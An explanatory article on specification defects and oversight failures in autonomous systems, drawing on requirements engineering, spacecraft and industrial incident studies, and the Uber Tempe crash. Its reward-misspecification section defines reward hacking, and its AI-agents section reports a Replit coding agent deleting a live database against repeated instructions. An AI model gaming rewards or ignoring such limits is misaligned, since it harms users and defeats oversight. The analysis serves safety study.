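# Specification errors and oversight failures in autonomous system deployments

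## What a specification is and how it can be wrong

An autonomous system is a machine or program that acts for long stretches without a person choosing each action. Examples include driverless cars, delivery robots and AI agents that write and run software. The makers of such a system therefore have to decide in advance what it should do. They write requirements, rules and limits, and for a system that learns they may also write rewards or principles of behaviour. These make up the *specification*, the stated goal of the system. The *intent* is what the people responsible want the system to do, whether or not anyone has written it down.

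A *specification defect* is a difference between the specification and the intent behind it, so a system can meet the specification without doing what was intended. An *implementation error* is a difference between the specification and what the engineers built. If a delivery robot has a speed limit of 6 kilometres an hour but drives at 9 because a programmer mixed up two units, that is an implementation error. If it keeps to 6 on a pavement full of schoolchildren, where its makers would have wanted 2, that is a specification defect, because the programmer implemented the limit correctly but the limit was too high.

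Even a one-line instruction can be read in more than one way. *Intent Formalization* (Lahiri, 2026) gives the example of a request to remove duplicates from a list of whole numbers. Given 1, 2, 3, 2, 4, one programmer might keep a single copy of each number and return 1, 2, 3, 4, while another might drop every number that occurs more than once and return 1, 3, 4. The request allows both readings, and only the person who made it knows which is right.

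Safety engineers need to distinguish flawed requirements from coding errors to know where to look for problems. In *System Safety in Computer-Controlled Automotive Systems*, Leveson traces almost all software-related accidents of the preceding two decades to flawed requirements rather than coding errors. In one case, software on a military aircraft kept the load balanced as it released bombs and empty fuel tanks. It continued to release them when the aircraft was upside down, and they dented the wing. Leveson's cases come from aviation, so the proportion may differ in other fields.

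### Why verification cannot find the defect

Engineers distinguish *verification*, which checks that a system meets its specification, from *validation*, which checks that it does what people want. Tests verify a program on a finite number of inputs, while a mathematical proof can cover all of them. Both compare the program only with its specification, not with what people intended. If the specification is wrong, even a perfect proof guarantees only that the program meets the wrong specification.

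*Verus-SpecGym* (Agarwal, Neamtu and colleagues, 2026) describes this in terms of sets. Let I be the set of input–output pairs the user would accept, and F the set the formal specification accepts. A proof shows that, for every input the specification allows, the program's input and output form a pair in F. It does not show whether F equals I. If F contains pairs outside I, the specification is too weak and a wrong program can pass. If F lacks pairs that belong to I, the specification is too strong and a correct program may fail. These plain terms are safer than "sound", which Agarwal and colleagues use for a specification that accepts nothing wrong and Lahiri uses for one that rejects nothing right. Engineers tend to notice when a specification demands too much of outputs, because good programs fail the check, but nothing alerts them when it demands too little.

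Lahiri gives an example of a flawed specification that expert reviewers rated "strong". GPT-4 wrote it for a program that finds the elements two lists have in common. It required every element of the result to occur in both lists and allowed no repeats. But the empty list satisfies both conditions for any inputs, so a program that always returned an empty list could be proved correct. An automated method exposed the gap by taking test cases with known answers, swapping in wrong answers, and counting how many of them the specification rejected. The fix was to change "only if" to "if and only if".

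The method works because someone who knew the intent supplied the right answers. As Lahiri argues, the user is the only authority on whether a specification is correct. Tests capture a sample of the user's judgement, and the size of that sample matters. Agarwal and colleagues asked AI models to write formal specifications for 581 programming-contest problems, then checked them against the official tests and against inputs that contestants had devised to break each other's programs. The best model wrote specifications that passed every test on 77.8% of the problems, and other leading models did so on 51.1% to 57.8%. The models often failed on problems for which they could write correct code. A language model acting as judge missed 26% of the failures that the tests caught.

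Those results date from May 2026, and newer models may do better. The logical point stays the same, and it matters more as proofs become easier to produce. *AuXSpec* (2026), published in November, treats specification as a barrier that becomes more important as AI gets better at code and proofs. It doesn't help much that software tools accept a specification as well formed, because, as *Beyond Type-checking* (2026) points out, a formula with no syntax or type errors can still express the wrong relation.

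### Domain assumptions, specification and requirement

So far the intent has been something in the user's head. Requirements engineering, the branch of software engineering that works out what a system should do, has a way of taking it apart. Two software researchers, Pamela Zave and Michael Jackson, developed it in the 1990s. Zave recalls that the two felt unable to write meaningful specifications until they understood basic matters such as control and the meaning of requirements. Their central relation is

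D, S ⊢ R

R is the *requirement*, a condition the customer wants to hold in the world. D stands for the *domain assumptions*, claims about the world or people that must be true for the plan to work. S describes what the machine must do, only in terms of things it can sense or control. The sign ⊢ means that R follows logically from D and S together. In *The meaning of requirements*, Jackson (1997) writes E for D and adds that the deduction must need no further knowledge of the environment. Godfrey, Berry and Trefler (2023) teach the relation as the Zave–Jackson Validation Formula in *A reference model for requirements engineering*.

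Zave and Jackson reserve the word "specification" for S, but in everyday use it also covers the written requirement. A specification defect in this wider sense can come from R, D or S, since a fault in any of them can result in a system that works as specified but doesn't do what was intended.

Jackson and Zave (1995), in *Deriving Specifications from Requirements*, work through the relation on a coin-operated turnstile at a zoo. The zoo requires that entries never exceed payments, and that people who have paid can get in. The controlling computer has no sensor for an entry. It receives a signal when a coin drops and another when a visitor pushes the barrier to its halfway position, and it can lock or unlock the barrier. The requirement therefore cannot serve as the computer's instructions. Three facts about the turnstile bridge the gap. Each entry follows its own push, nobody can push a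 locked barrier, and hydraulic damping keeps successive pushes at least 760 milliseconds apart. It is then enough for the computer to maintain the second half of

entries ≤ pushes ≤ coins

because the mechanism guarantees the first half. When pushes equal coins, the computer must keep the barrier locked or, if it is open, lock it within 760 milliseconds. When there is a coin in credit and the barrier is locked, it must unlock within 250.

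R, D and S can each be wrong separately. R would be wrong if the zoo required payments and entries to alternate. Engineers could derive S from it correctly and build the system correctly, but a teacher could not pay for a whole class before the children went in. Jackson and Zave leave alternation out for this reason. D becomes false if the damping wears out and two children can push through within half a second. The computer still locks the gate within the time S allows, but one child enters without paying. S is wrong if someone types 960 instead of 760. R is still what the zoo wants and D is still true, but S and D together no longer guarantee R.

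Given written versions of D and R, a proof checker could catch the typing mistake but not the other two. Finding the fault in R requires someone who knows how the zoo treats school parties, and finding the fault in D requires someone to inspect the turnstile.

A specification can be derived without error from a false assumption. Van Lamsweerde's *From Worlds to Machines* describes a car that releases its handbrake when the driver wants to start. Software can't sense what the driver wants, so the engineers reason that a driver who wants to start presses the accelerator, and that pressing it raises the motor speed. They specify that the brake should release when the motor speed rises. On a hot day, the air conditioning also raises the motor speed, and the brake releases even though the driver doesn't intend to start.

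### True and misspecified rewards

Some requirements cannot be written out in full. *Specifying Safety Requirements for Machine Learning Components in Autonomous Systems* (Shahbeigi and Hawkins, 2025) gives the example of "pedestrian", a concept that a driverless car needs but nobody can define completely. Developers instead train the system on labelled examples, but the concept's ambiguity carries over into the labels. In one experiment the paper cites, people labelled the same web pages twice, four weeks apart, and agreed with their own earlier labels only 81% of the time on average.

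Reinforcement learning is another way to train a system without writing out the behaviour. A program or a second model gives each output a score, called the *reward signal*, and training makes high-scoring outputs more likely. The reward serves as the specification. It is usually a *proxy*, something measurable that stands in for a goal that is hard to measure.

Yan and Hewitt (2026), in *Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, give a definition that matches the one for specification defects. The *true reward*, rₜ, scores an output by the intent of the task. The *misspecified reward*, rₘ, favours something else. For a query q and an output o, *reward hacking* occurs when

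rₘ(q, o) > rₜ(q, o)

In one of their tasks, a model has to score two answers that people liked equally. The true reward is highest, at 1, for an even split. The misspecified reward is highest when the model gives 0.9 to the answer from a Gemini model and 0.1 to the one from a Claude model. That output is a hack because it scores 1 on the misspecified reward but 0.6 on the true one. In another task, the true reward requires a program to pass all ten of its tests, and the misspecified reward requires it to pass some and fail some. This second misspecified reward is cruder than most real mistakes because it rejects fully correct programs. An ordinary faulty *verifier*, the program or model that decides whether an output counts as correct, accepts good solutions as well as the bad ones it fails to catch.

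The definition suits a laboratory, where the experimenters write both rewards and put them on one scale, but its results depend on that scale. In both of these tasks the two rewards run from 0 to 1. Adding two points to every misspecified score, but not to the true scores, would make every output a hack, even though the misspecified reward would still favour the same outputs. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) avoids this problem by calling a reward misspecified when it does not preserve the true objective's ranking of outputs. It uses "reward hacking" only when training shifts a model towards outputs that score high on the proxy and do worse by the true objective. Outside the laboratory no one has the true reward as a formula, so under either definition somebody has to judge outputs against the intent.

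In Zave and Jackson's terms, the true reward corresponds to the requirements (R) and the misspecified reward to the specification (S). The domain knowledge (D) is the assumption that high-scoring outputs are the ones the makers want. If that assumption is false, a model can still get the maximum score, and checking the score would not reveal the problem.

### Six kinds of defect

The cases below involve an invented robot that delivers groceries along town pavements. Its makers want the food to arrive soon and in good condition, and they want the robot not to harm or bother anyone on the way. They give the robot a list of rules and train its route planner with a reward. In every case, the robot obeys the rules and the planner earns a high reward.

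The rules cover red and green signals at crossings, but not dark ones. When a power cut turns the signals off, the robot defaults to waiting at the kerb, and the ice cream melts. This is an *omitted case*, a situation in which the makers would have wanted something particular but wrote nothing for it. Leveson counts unhandled states and conditions as one of the two main forms of flawed requirement.

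Leveson's other form is the wrong assumption. The robot crosses on green because its makers assumed green meant the cars had stopped. But at one junction, turning cars get a green light at the same time. The rule depends on a *false domain assumption*, which rereading the rule will not reveal.

*The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt, 2022) distinguishes three ways that rewards in particular can be wrong. One is to reward a *poor proxy* for the intended goal. Suppose the robot's makers want short delivery times but reward average speed, because the wheels already record it. The planner learns to send the robot on a long loop round the park, where nothing slows it down. Pan and colleagues produced the same effect in a traffic simulation. When they rewarded average speed instead of short travel time, larger models kept a car from merging onto a highway, because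 the many cars already there then moved faster.

A *wrong trade-off* occurs when the reward includes the right quantities but gives them the wrong weights. Suppose the makers now reward fast delivery itself and subtract a penalty each time a pedestrian has to step aside. If the penalty equals a tenth of a minute of delivery time, a short cut through the market that saves two minutes increases the reward as long as fewer than twenty people have to jump out of the way.

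They raise the penalty. But only fixed cameras on the high street count displaced pedestrians, so the planner moves the robots into side streets, where the pavements are narrower and nobody counts. The measure has the *wrong scope*. Pan and colleagues give a similar example of a city that monitors speeds only on its highways and so pushes congestion onto local roads.

Finally, one of the rules requires a robot to wait its turn at the kerb ramp. That bothered no one when the town had two robots, but with forty, the queue keeps wheelchair users off the ramp for much of the day. The rule has become an *outdated requirement*, one that was right when its makers wrote it but no longer is. In this case the robots changed the environment. Jackson allows for this by requiring D to describe the environment as it will be once the machine is running, though human habits and traffic patterns are very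 hard to predict.

These kinds of error overlap. An outdated requirement often rests on an assumption that used to be true, and a poor proxy always involves an assumption that the measure follows the goal. Separating them is still useful because they call for different checks. A reviewer looking for omitted cases starts by asking what else could happen, while one checking a trade-off starts by asking what the makers would give up for what. The kinds may also differ in how much damage they do. Among the nine flawed rewards that Pan and colleagues built by hand, only one of the four with wrong weights made the true reward fall, compared with three of the four that used a substitute measure, but nine cases are too few to establish a rate.

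### The stages a specification passes through

A defect can enter at several stages between the original intention and the working system, and different people have the chance to notice it at each stage.

| Stage | What happens | Who looks |
|---|---|---|
| Writing | Makers turn the intent into requirements and state some of their assumptions | Customers, experts on the domain, requirements and safety engineers |
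| Encoding | Engineers turn requirements into code, limits, rewards and training data | Programmers, machine-learning engineers, data labellers |
| Review | Readers compare the encoded version with the requirements | Colleagues, safety engineers, sometimes an AI model |
| Testing | Testers run the system; for AI models they run *evaluations*, tests of abilities or behaviour | Test engineers, evaluators inside and outside the company |
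| Approval | Someone with authority accepts the evidence and permits use | Managers, safety boards, regulators |
| Operation | The system acts on the specification in the world | Remote staff, users, bystanders |
| Change | Makers revise the specification after an incident or for a new use | Developers, the person responsible for safety |

Real projects go back and forth between these stages. Shahbeigi and Hawkins describe SACE, an eight-stage method for assuring the safety of autonomous systems. It runs in repeated cycles alongside the engineering and produces evidence for a *safety case*, a written argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Its fourth stage covers how requirements pass from the whole system down to its parts. At each level, engineers must preserve the intent of the level above. Besides recording which requirement came from which, they must justify why the lower-level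 requirements are sufficient. A companion method, AMLAS, covers parts that learn. According to Shahbeigi and Hawkins, neither method gives detailed guidance on how to write a good safety requirement for such a part.

People further along the table tend to know less of the original intent. The grocer who ordered the robots can say what a good delivery is, but the test engineer may have only the document, and the wheelchair user who finds the ramp blocked has never seen the rules. Leveson wants the makers to set up channels for such reports before the system goes into use. She also wants them to keep the assumptions from the *hazard analysis*, the systematic search for ways a system could cause harm even when nothing in it breaks, and to continue checking them during operation. For the robots, one such assumption would be the number of machines in the town, so somebody would have to review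 the ramp rule before the third one arrived.

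## What incident studies show about where errors enter

Engineers want to know which of these stages introduces the most defects, because extra checking would help most there. Researchers have tried to find out by collecting accidents or faults and assigning a cause to each.

### Accidents in industrial control systems

A much-quoted count comes from *Out of control* (2003), a booklet on control system failures by the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), Britain's workplace safety regulator. It describes 12 incidents, including a fatal crushing, an amputation and a drilling rig that began to list, and summarises 22 more. FMLink's *HSE publication helps FMs keep control systems safe* (2004) lists the primary causes as percentages, from which the number of incidents for each cause can be calculated.

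| Primary cause | Share | Incidents |
|---|---|---|
| Inadequate specification | 44% | 15 |
| Changes after commissioning | 20% | 7 |
| Design and implementation | 15% | 5 |
| Operation and maintenance | 15% | 5 |
| Installation and commissioning | 6% | 2 |

On these figures, 22 of the 34 errors entered before the system started operating. HSE left the analysis unchanged from the booklet's first edition in 1995, so all the incidents happened more than thirty years ago.

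The sample is also small. If the 34 incidents were a random sample of all control-system failures, 15 out of 34 would give a 95% confidence interval of roughly 29% to 61% for the share of specification errors. It isn't certain that specification errors are the most common cause. If they and later changes were equally common, a split at least as uneven as 15 to 7 would still occur about 13% of the time. The sample probably wasn't random either, since HSE wrote the booklet to raise awareness, using incidents in which "obvious defects could have been prevented".

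### Spacecraft faults before and after launch

Accident collections leave out the errors that someone caught in time. Lutz (1993), in *Analyzing software requirements errors in safety-critical embedded systems*, studied such errors, which testers found in the software of Voyager and Galileo, two NASA missions to the outer planets. Lutz classed 87 of the Voyager errors and 122 of the Galileo errors as safety-related, meaning they could have had significant or catastrophic effects.

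Lutz traced each program fault to the human error that caused it, and then to the flaw in the working process that made that error likely. For example, a program might exchange wrong data with another component because a programmer misunderstood the interface specification. That misunderstanding might have resulted from poor communication between the programmers and the systems engineers.

In about half of the safety-related faults (52% on Voyager, 47% on Galileo), the software had the required function but performed it incorrectly. Others involved missing operations, wrong values in a condition or limit, or faulty interactions with other components (interface faults). The interface faults came overwhelmingly from poor communication between teams rather than within them. The other kinds of fault came mainly from people failing to recognise or understand a requirement, and in nearly half of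 those safety-related cases a requirement was missing.

Unlike HSE, Lutz had a comparison group. The same testers had also logged errors that posed no danger, and these more often originated in the design phase. Lutz therefore has evidence that dangerous errors start in the requirements more often than harmless ones do, which is a narrower claim than the HSE table seems to support.

In *Operational Anomalies as a Cause of Safety-Critical Requirements Evolution*, Lutz and Mikulski examined the 189 most critical anomaly reports filed after launch on seven spacecraft missions. Operators file these reports whenever a spacecraft behaves unexpectedly, even if nothing has broken. Engineers changed the flight software in response to 44 of the 189. In 15 cases they changed only code, in nine they changed only the design, and in 11 they added a new requirement. Seven of the new requirements dealt with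 rare events, such as a debris cloud that interfered with a spacecraft's ability to determine its position. The other four made the software compensate for hardware, for instance after a damaged solar panel failed to deploy as planned.

Lutz and Mikulski were surprised that the problem was nearly always something the requirements had left out, and rarely an existing requirement that was wrong. They take this as a sign that testing had already removed most requirements defects. That seems plausible, although testers can only try situations that occur to them, so the omissions that survive testing will tend to be ones nobody thought of.

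The total depends on what counts as a requirements problem. In *Resolving Requirements Discovery in Testing and Operations*, Lutz and Mikulski used a wider definition on the same 189 reports and counted 25 instead of 11. They added seven cases that engineers had solved with a new operating procedure, and seven in which the software was right but the people running it had misunderstood what it should do. By the same definition, 65 of 326 reports from tests of two Mars rovers involved requirements problems.

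Testers' misunderstandings can warn of mistakes that operators might make. Lutz and Mikulski (2004), in *Ongoing Requirements Discovery in High-Integrity Systems*, describe a tester who sent commands to a unit that was switched off and expected the unit to reject them. It carried them out when it next started, as the specification required. Nothing needed fixing, but an operator with the same expectation could have caused a serious problem in flight.

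### Five lost missions

Leveson is a major source of the claim that most software accidents start with flawed requirements, and supports it with accident investigations and Lutz's data. In *The Role of Software in Spacecraft Accidents*, Leveson compared five missions that went wrong in the late 1990s and concluded that in most cases the parts worked as specified but their combined behaviour was disastrous. The Mars Polar Lander is the clearest example. Its leg sensors were known to give a brief false signal when the legs unfolded, but the software requirements did not mention this. The software probably took the signal for a touchdown and shut off the engines 40 metres above the ground.

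The other four fit less neatly. The European rocket Ariane 5 exploded because of specification and design errors in software reused from Ariane 4. The Milstar satellite ended up in a useless orbit after an engineer entered one wrong constant, which is an implementation error by the definitions used here. Controllers lost contact with the solar observatory SOHO for four months after its operators changed their procedures and then made mistakes carrying them out.

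The Mars Climate Orbiter's units error could be classified as an implementation error or a specification defect, depending on the account. Its ground software supplied thruster data in English units instead of metric ones. The official report attributes this to programmers who did not follow the interface specification, but the journalist James Oberg wrote that NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL) had never specified the units.

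The factors common to the five accidents are mostly organisational. Leveson found that in all of them people were overconfident, responsibility was so divided that nobody was in charge of the whole, and information did not reach the people who needed it. Before the Milstar launch, an engineer at the launch site noticed the strange readings and reported them by voicemail and email, but never spoke to the engineers who had set the constant.

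### AI agents and automated vehicles

Most of the recent counts concern AI agents, programs in which a language model decides which tools to use. In *Replication of Agentic Security Events*, Wang, Alam and colleagues (2026) collected 253 reports of agent incidents and checked them against the most detailed sources available. They corrected 76 of the records. Two more conflicted with their sources, including a headline that attributed the deletion of a season of a Swedish television programme to an AI agent, when the broadcaster's investigation had found people responsible. Of the 72 incidents in their study that did real-world harm, 62 involved no attacker, and in those the agent did what its task called for but missed an ordinary hazard.

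This looks a lot like the older pattern, since a hazard that nobody mentioned to the agent is an omitted case or a false domain assumption. But the 62 can't simply be counted as specification defects, as the best-known example shows. In July 2025 a coding agent from the company Replit deleted a customer's live database. The report attributes the deletion to a database shared between the development work and the live site, which meant routine actions could destroy real data. However, the customer had also told the agent many times to change nothing without permission, and the agent disobeyed. Ignoring a good rule is a different fault from following a bad one and needs a different repair.

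A 2025 study by Cemri and colleagues gives a more direct figure for specification, in systems where several AI agents work together. They attributed about 42% of failures to specification and system design and about 37% to poor coordination between agents, according to *Beyond the Leaderboard* (2026). The 42% is close to HSE's 44%, but the two figures measure different things. Cemri and colleagues examined records of agents attempting set tasks, not accidents, and their specification category includes vague descriptions of each agent's role and missing rules for when to stop.

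Later papers also use the label inconsistently. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) adds the two shares together and attributes 79% of failures to specification and coordination rather than to the underlying models. *The Six Sigma Agent* (2026) describes the first category as architectural flaws, such as badly routed tasks and competition for resources, and doesn't mention specification.

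Collections of agent incidents are also far from random samples. Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf*, drew 695 incidents from two public repositories. They found 20 entries with "agent" in the title in one repository and 16 in the other, but only six of these incidents appeared in both. Kumar, HN and colleagues (2026), in *The Agent Incident Registry*, found real harm in 81 (24%) of the 336 records in which a generative AI agent had acted. They warn that this share reflects what the registry collects, including demonstrations by researchers, and does not measure the risk of using agents.

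*Learning from the Failure of Autonomous and Intelligent Systems* (Macrae, 2022) examines 48 reports on the 2018 crash in which an automated Uber test car killed a pedestrian. Macrae sorted the sources of risk into five domains: structural, organisational, technological, epistemic (to do with what people knew) and cultural. The crash had causes in all five, so a count that allows one primary cause per accident would have recorded only one of them.

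So the older pattern holds loosely for AI agents. Much of the harm happens without an attacker, in situations that the instructions or setup did not provide for. None of these studies measures how often the specification was at fault rather than the agent's failure to follow it, so they can't confirm or replace HSE's 44% figure.

### The hindsight objection

Some researchers doubt that such counts measure much. Johnson and Holloway, in *Questioning the Role of Requirements Engineering*, argue that many of them rest on hindsight. After an accident, people can easily reason that the engineers would have fixed the problem if they had known about it, so someone must have failed to capture a requirement. This reasoning can make any accident count as a missing requirement. Even a cracked solder joint could be blamed on a specification that didn't require the system to tolerate cracked solder.

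In October 2002, a Boeing 717 lost power in its right engine shortly after take-off from Launceston, Australia. The engine's electronic controller had two channels, so that one could take over from the other, but both had failed. In one channel, some bits in an unused part of the memory had flipped from 1 to 0, and the memory failed its integrity checks. In the other, solder joints had cracked. The controller cut the power to the fuel valve, which sprang shut, and the crew landed on the remaining engine.

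An analyst could call the memory fault a requirements error, because the engineers had made a wrong assumption about conditions in flight. It could equally be called a design error, since programmers decide how to fill unused memory during detailed design, or a testing error, if nobody had checked the design against a general requirement to survive flipped bits. None of these labels covers the solder joints, which the same temperature changes could crack in both channels because both used the same kind of resistor pack.

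Ladkin and Sieker (2014), in *Notes on Properties Needed in Software Safety Requirements*, give a more general reason why such labels are uncertain. In practice, requirements work and design overlap, because design decisions change what the requirements need to cover. Assigning an error to one phase is therefore partly a choice.

The categories a study uses also affect its results. Johnson and Holloway compare two large counts of software bugs. Vinter attributed 24% of more than 1,000 reports to requirements, while Beizer attributed only 8% of more than 16,000. Vinter used nine categories and Beizer several dozen, which Johnson and Holloway think explains the gap better than any difference in the engineers' skill. Newer studies also differ in their categories. *Characterizing Faults in Agentic AI* (2026), for example, divides 385 faults from agent systems among 12 root causes, while HSE used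 five.

| Study | What the researchers sorted | Share assigned to requirements or specification |
|---|---|---|
| HSE | 34 control-system incidents | 44% |
| Cemri and colleagues | Failures of multi-agent systems on set tasks | About 42%, including system design |
| Vinter | Over 1,000 bug reports from seven embedded-software projects | 24% |
| Lutz and Mikulski, testing | 326 reports on two Mars rovers | 20% |
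| Lutz and Mikulski, after launch | 189 critical reports on seven spacecraft | 13%, or 6% counting only new flight-software requirements |
| Beizer | Over 16,000 bug reports from US government projects | 8% |

In 1998, Ladkin quoted a figure of over 90% of failures in safety-critical systems, which is far higher than any in the table. He attributed it to a JPL study "that has become folklore", and Johnson and Holloway cite claims of this kind as an example of sweeping generalisation.

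Even citations of the same source can give different numbers. Johnson and Holloway cite the HSE booklet for a breakdown of 40% requirements, 26% hardware, 17% system use, 11% software bugs and 6% maintenance, which does not match the five categories above. Hodgins (2024), in *Design and implementation of safety systems*, repeats the 44% but explains it as choosing the wrong equipment for the job. The article's classification scheme, however, defines the category as requirements for what a safety system must do and how reliably.

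Choosing one primary cause is a further problem. SOE, a British engineering society, reports that an HSE analysis of 100 serious incidents almost always found more than one cause. *The CASE Framework* (2026) gives each AI agent incident one of four primary codes. Three are based on the mechanism behind the incident. The fourth applies if a correctly designed single agent would have prevented the incident, so its definition relies on hindsight. The coders' choices of secondary causes overlapped by an average of only 0.173, where 1 means identical choices.

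### What survives the objection

Defenders of the counts can answer part of this criticism well. Investigators can establish whether a system did what its documents required by reading the documents. The Mars Polar Lander's software requirements, for example, did not describe the false signals, and this is true with or without hindsight. Lutz's comparison also holds up fairly well. Hindsight should inflate the share of requirements errors among both harmless and dangerous faults, so it does not easily explain a difference between them. The exception would be if knowing that a fault was dangerous made the analyst look harder for a missing requirement.

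It is harder to show that a different specification or setup would have prevented the harm. This is a claim about something that did not happen, and for aircraft and spacecraft nobody can rerun the accident. For software agents it is possible to come close. Wang, Alam and colleagues rebuilt 96 incidents offline, each with a matched control from which they removed only the hazard that the report blamed. They then ran current AI models in both versions and measured

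τ = P(harm | hazard present) − P(harm | hazard removed)

If an incident report has correctly identified a cause, the mistake should occur more often when that cause is present. In the Replit replication, the models wiped the live data in about half of the sessions when the tests used the live database, and in none of the 15 sessions when the tests used a temporary one. Across all the replications, five models made the reported mistake in 18% to 33% of runs with the hazard and in at most 1% without it. A warning that named the hazard and its consequence reduced the harm for every model. Most of the harm remained when the warning was replaced with a note of the same length that did not mention the hazard, which suggests that missing information was a large part of the problem.

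This is much better evidence than an analyst's judgement, but it shows only that the hazard was *a* cause of the harm, not that it was the main one. Taking the live database's password away from the agent would also have saved the data, and someone classifying incidents could just as well file the case under excessive permissions. The researchers also took the hazard from a report written after the event, so we can't infer from the result whether the people involved should have spotted it beforehand.

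The hindsight objection is strongest on that question, and Lutz and Mikulski concede much of it. They found it difficult to see how better requirements work during development could have prevented the need for the 11 requirements that engineers added after launch. Some of these additions didn't correct software errors. As they put it, "What broke was not always what got fixed", because engineers can send new software to a spacecraft but can't physically repair it. They still recommend a thorough hazard analysis, since seven of the 11 involved rare events that a determined search might have found.

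Investigators rarely ask how engineers wrote and reviewed the requirements, though they would need to know this to judge what people could have foreseen. Leveson found that in several of the spacecraft reports, investigators blamed the software without examining in depth how its makers had developed it. After the engine failure in Australia, the manufacturer changed the memory pattern and the resistor mountings, and the operator began checking fault codes more often. None of the recommendations addressed how the manufacturer wrote its requirements.

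## Missing cases in the rules of two self-driving cars

Investigators traced two crashes of self-driving cars as far as individual design rules. The Uber crash that Macrae studied killed a woman in Tempe, Arizona, in March 2018. In October 2023, a driverless taxi run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors (GM), hit a woman in San Francisco and then dragged her along the street. Both cars recorded in detail what they detected and did, so it is possible to see which rule applied at which moment. Uber's system reported no failures during the trip, and Cruise's investigators found no hardware or software fault that could have contributed. Both cars misread what was in front of them and then followed their designers' rules.

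### Tempe: from detection to impact

On the night of 18 March 2018, a Volvo SUV was on its second lap of an 11-mile test route. Uber had fitted it with an *automated driving system* (ADS), the hardware and software that drive a vehicle in place of a human. An operator sat behind the wheel to take over in an emergency. A 49-year-old woman was pushing a bicycle across North Mill Avenue ahead of the car, where the speed limit is 45 mph. The nearest crosswalk was 380 feet (116 metres) away. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) accident report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), includes the car's record of the next few seconds.

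| Seconds before impact | Speed (mph) | How the software classified her | Path it predicted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | 44.3 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | 44.6 | Other | Stationary |
| 4.2 | 44.8 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | 44.8 | Vehicle | Along the lane to the car's left |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | 44.7 | Vehicle and other, by turns | Stationary or along the left lane, by turns |
| 2.6 | 44.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
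| 2.5 | 44.6 | Bicycle | Along the left lane |
| 1.5 | 43.8 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's path |
| 1.2 | 43.2 | Bicycle | Fully in the car's path |
| 0.2 | 40.5 | Bicycle | Fully in the car's path |
| 0.02 | 39.0 | (operator takes the wheel) | |

The sensors first detected the pedestrian when the car was about 350 feet (107 metres) away, with ample room to stop. The car slowed slightly before the last 1.2 seconds, but only because its route turned right at the next junction. At 1.5 seconds before impact, the software planned to steer around her on the right, but she was walking from left to right, and 0.3 seconds later there was no longer room to pass.

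### Two rules for predicting movement

NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report*, a factual report from the same investigation, describes how the software predicted each object's path. The software sorted each object into one of four classes: vehicle, pedestrian, bicyclist or "other". It then assigned the object a *goal*, meaning what objects of that class usually do. For a vehicle or bicycle in a traffic lane, the goal was to travel along the lane. The software generated several possible paths from this goal and the object's *tracking history*, the record of where the sensors had already detected it.

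The software assigned no goal to pedestrians away from a crosswalk. It could still predict that they would cross, but only from their measured speed and only while it kept classifying them as pedestrians. It also assigned no goal to objects in the class "other", which it treated as stationary and counted as obstacles only if they were directly in the car's path.

Under the second rule, whenever an object's classification changed, the software stopped using the object's tracking history and started again from its current position. In Tempe this happened repeatedly, and after almost every change the software treated the woman as a new object that wasn't moving. When a classification lasted long enough to build up some history, the software predicted that she would travel along the left lane, as a vehicle or bicycle would. By 2.6 seconds before impact, she had walked out of the turn lanes and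 into the left through lane, and the sensors had tracked her for three seconds. But the software had just reclassified her as a bicycle, so it had only one position from which to predict her path.

The NTSB blames both rules, along with the failure to recognise her as a pedestrian. The rule that discarded her tracking history was probably the more important of the two. Without it, the software would have had a record of several seconds of steady sideways movement, whatever class it put her in. Giving pedestrians a goal of crossing the road would not have changed its predictions for her, because it never classified her as a pedestrian.

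Uber changed both rules after the crash. It then simulated the crash with software from September 2018, which recognised her as a pedestrian 4.5 seconds before the original impact, predicted that she would cross, and braked in time to avoid her. Uber had changed several things at once, so the simulation can't show how much each change contributed.

### The one-second delay

The third rule covered emergencies, which Uber defined as situations where preventing a collision would require braking harder than 7 metres per second squared (m/s²) or a *jerk* above 5 metres per second cubed (m/s³). Jerk is the rate at which braking increases. At 5 m/s³, a car that starts with its brakes off takes 1.4 seconds to reach 7 m/s².

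When the software detected an emergency, it suppressed braking for one second. During that second it checked whether the hazard was real and looked for another path, and the operator could take over. Nothing alerted the operator that the second had begun. If the hazard was still there afterwards and braking within the two limits would prevent the collision, the software braked as hard as the limits allowed. If braking within the limits would not prevent the collision, the software sounded an alarm and started to slow the car gradually, but did not brake hard just to make the collision less severe.

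In Tempe the delay began 1.2 seconds before impact, so the alarm sounded with 0.2 seconds left.

### Which limit mattered most

The following figures are the author's own estimates of what immediate braking would have achieved, calculated from the speeds in NTSB's timeline.

At 1.2 seconds before impact the car was travelling at 43.2 mph, or 19.31 m/s. It covered about 22 metres before it hit her. If it had braked over the same distance at a constant rate a, its speed on reaching her would follow from

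v² = v₀² − 2ad

At the 7 m/s² braking limit, a car travelling at 19.31 m/s slows to about 8 m/s (18 mph) over 22 m, since v² = 19.31² − 2 × 7 × 22 ≈ 65.

But the software also had to respect the jerk limit. If braking builds up from zero at 5 m/s³, then after t seconds

speed = v₀ − 2.5t²

distance = v₀t − (5/6)t³

The car covers the 22 metres in about 1.22 seconds. By then it has slowed only to 15.6 m/s, or 35 mph.

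| Braking in the last 22 metres | Speed at impact |
|---|---|
| As recorded, with the one-second delay | 39 mph |
| Immediate, up to 7 m/s², jerk limit of 5 m/s³ | About 35 mph |
| Immediate, up to 7 m/s², jerk limit of 20 m/s³ | About 24 mph |
| Immediate, at 7 m/s² with no jerk limit | About 18 mph |
| Immediate, at 9 m/s² with no jerk limit | Stops about a metre short |

The last row uses the braking that police measurements showed the car could achieve on that road. The 20 m/s³ in the third row is the limit Uber adopted after the crash.

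The jerk limit mattered most. With it in place, braking a second earlier would have reduced the impact speed by only about 4 mph. Removing it as well would have reduced the speed by another 17 mph. The braking would not have reached the 7 m/s² limit, because the jerk limit would have held it to about 6 m/s² by the time of impact.

Removing only the one-second delay would probably have reduced the impact speed by less than 4 mph. By 1.2 seconds before impact, the car could no longer avoid the collision within its braking limits, and the software did not brake hard in unavoidable collisions. Without the delay, it would have sounded the alarm a second earlier and slowed the car gradually.

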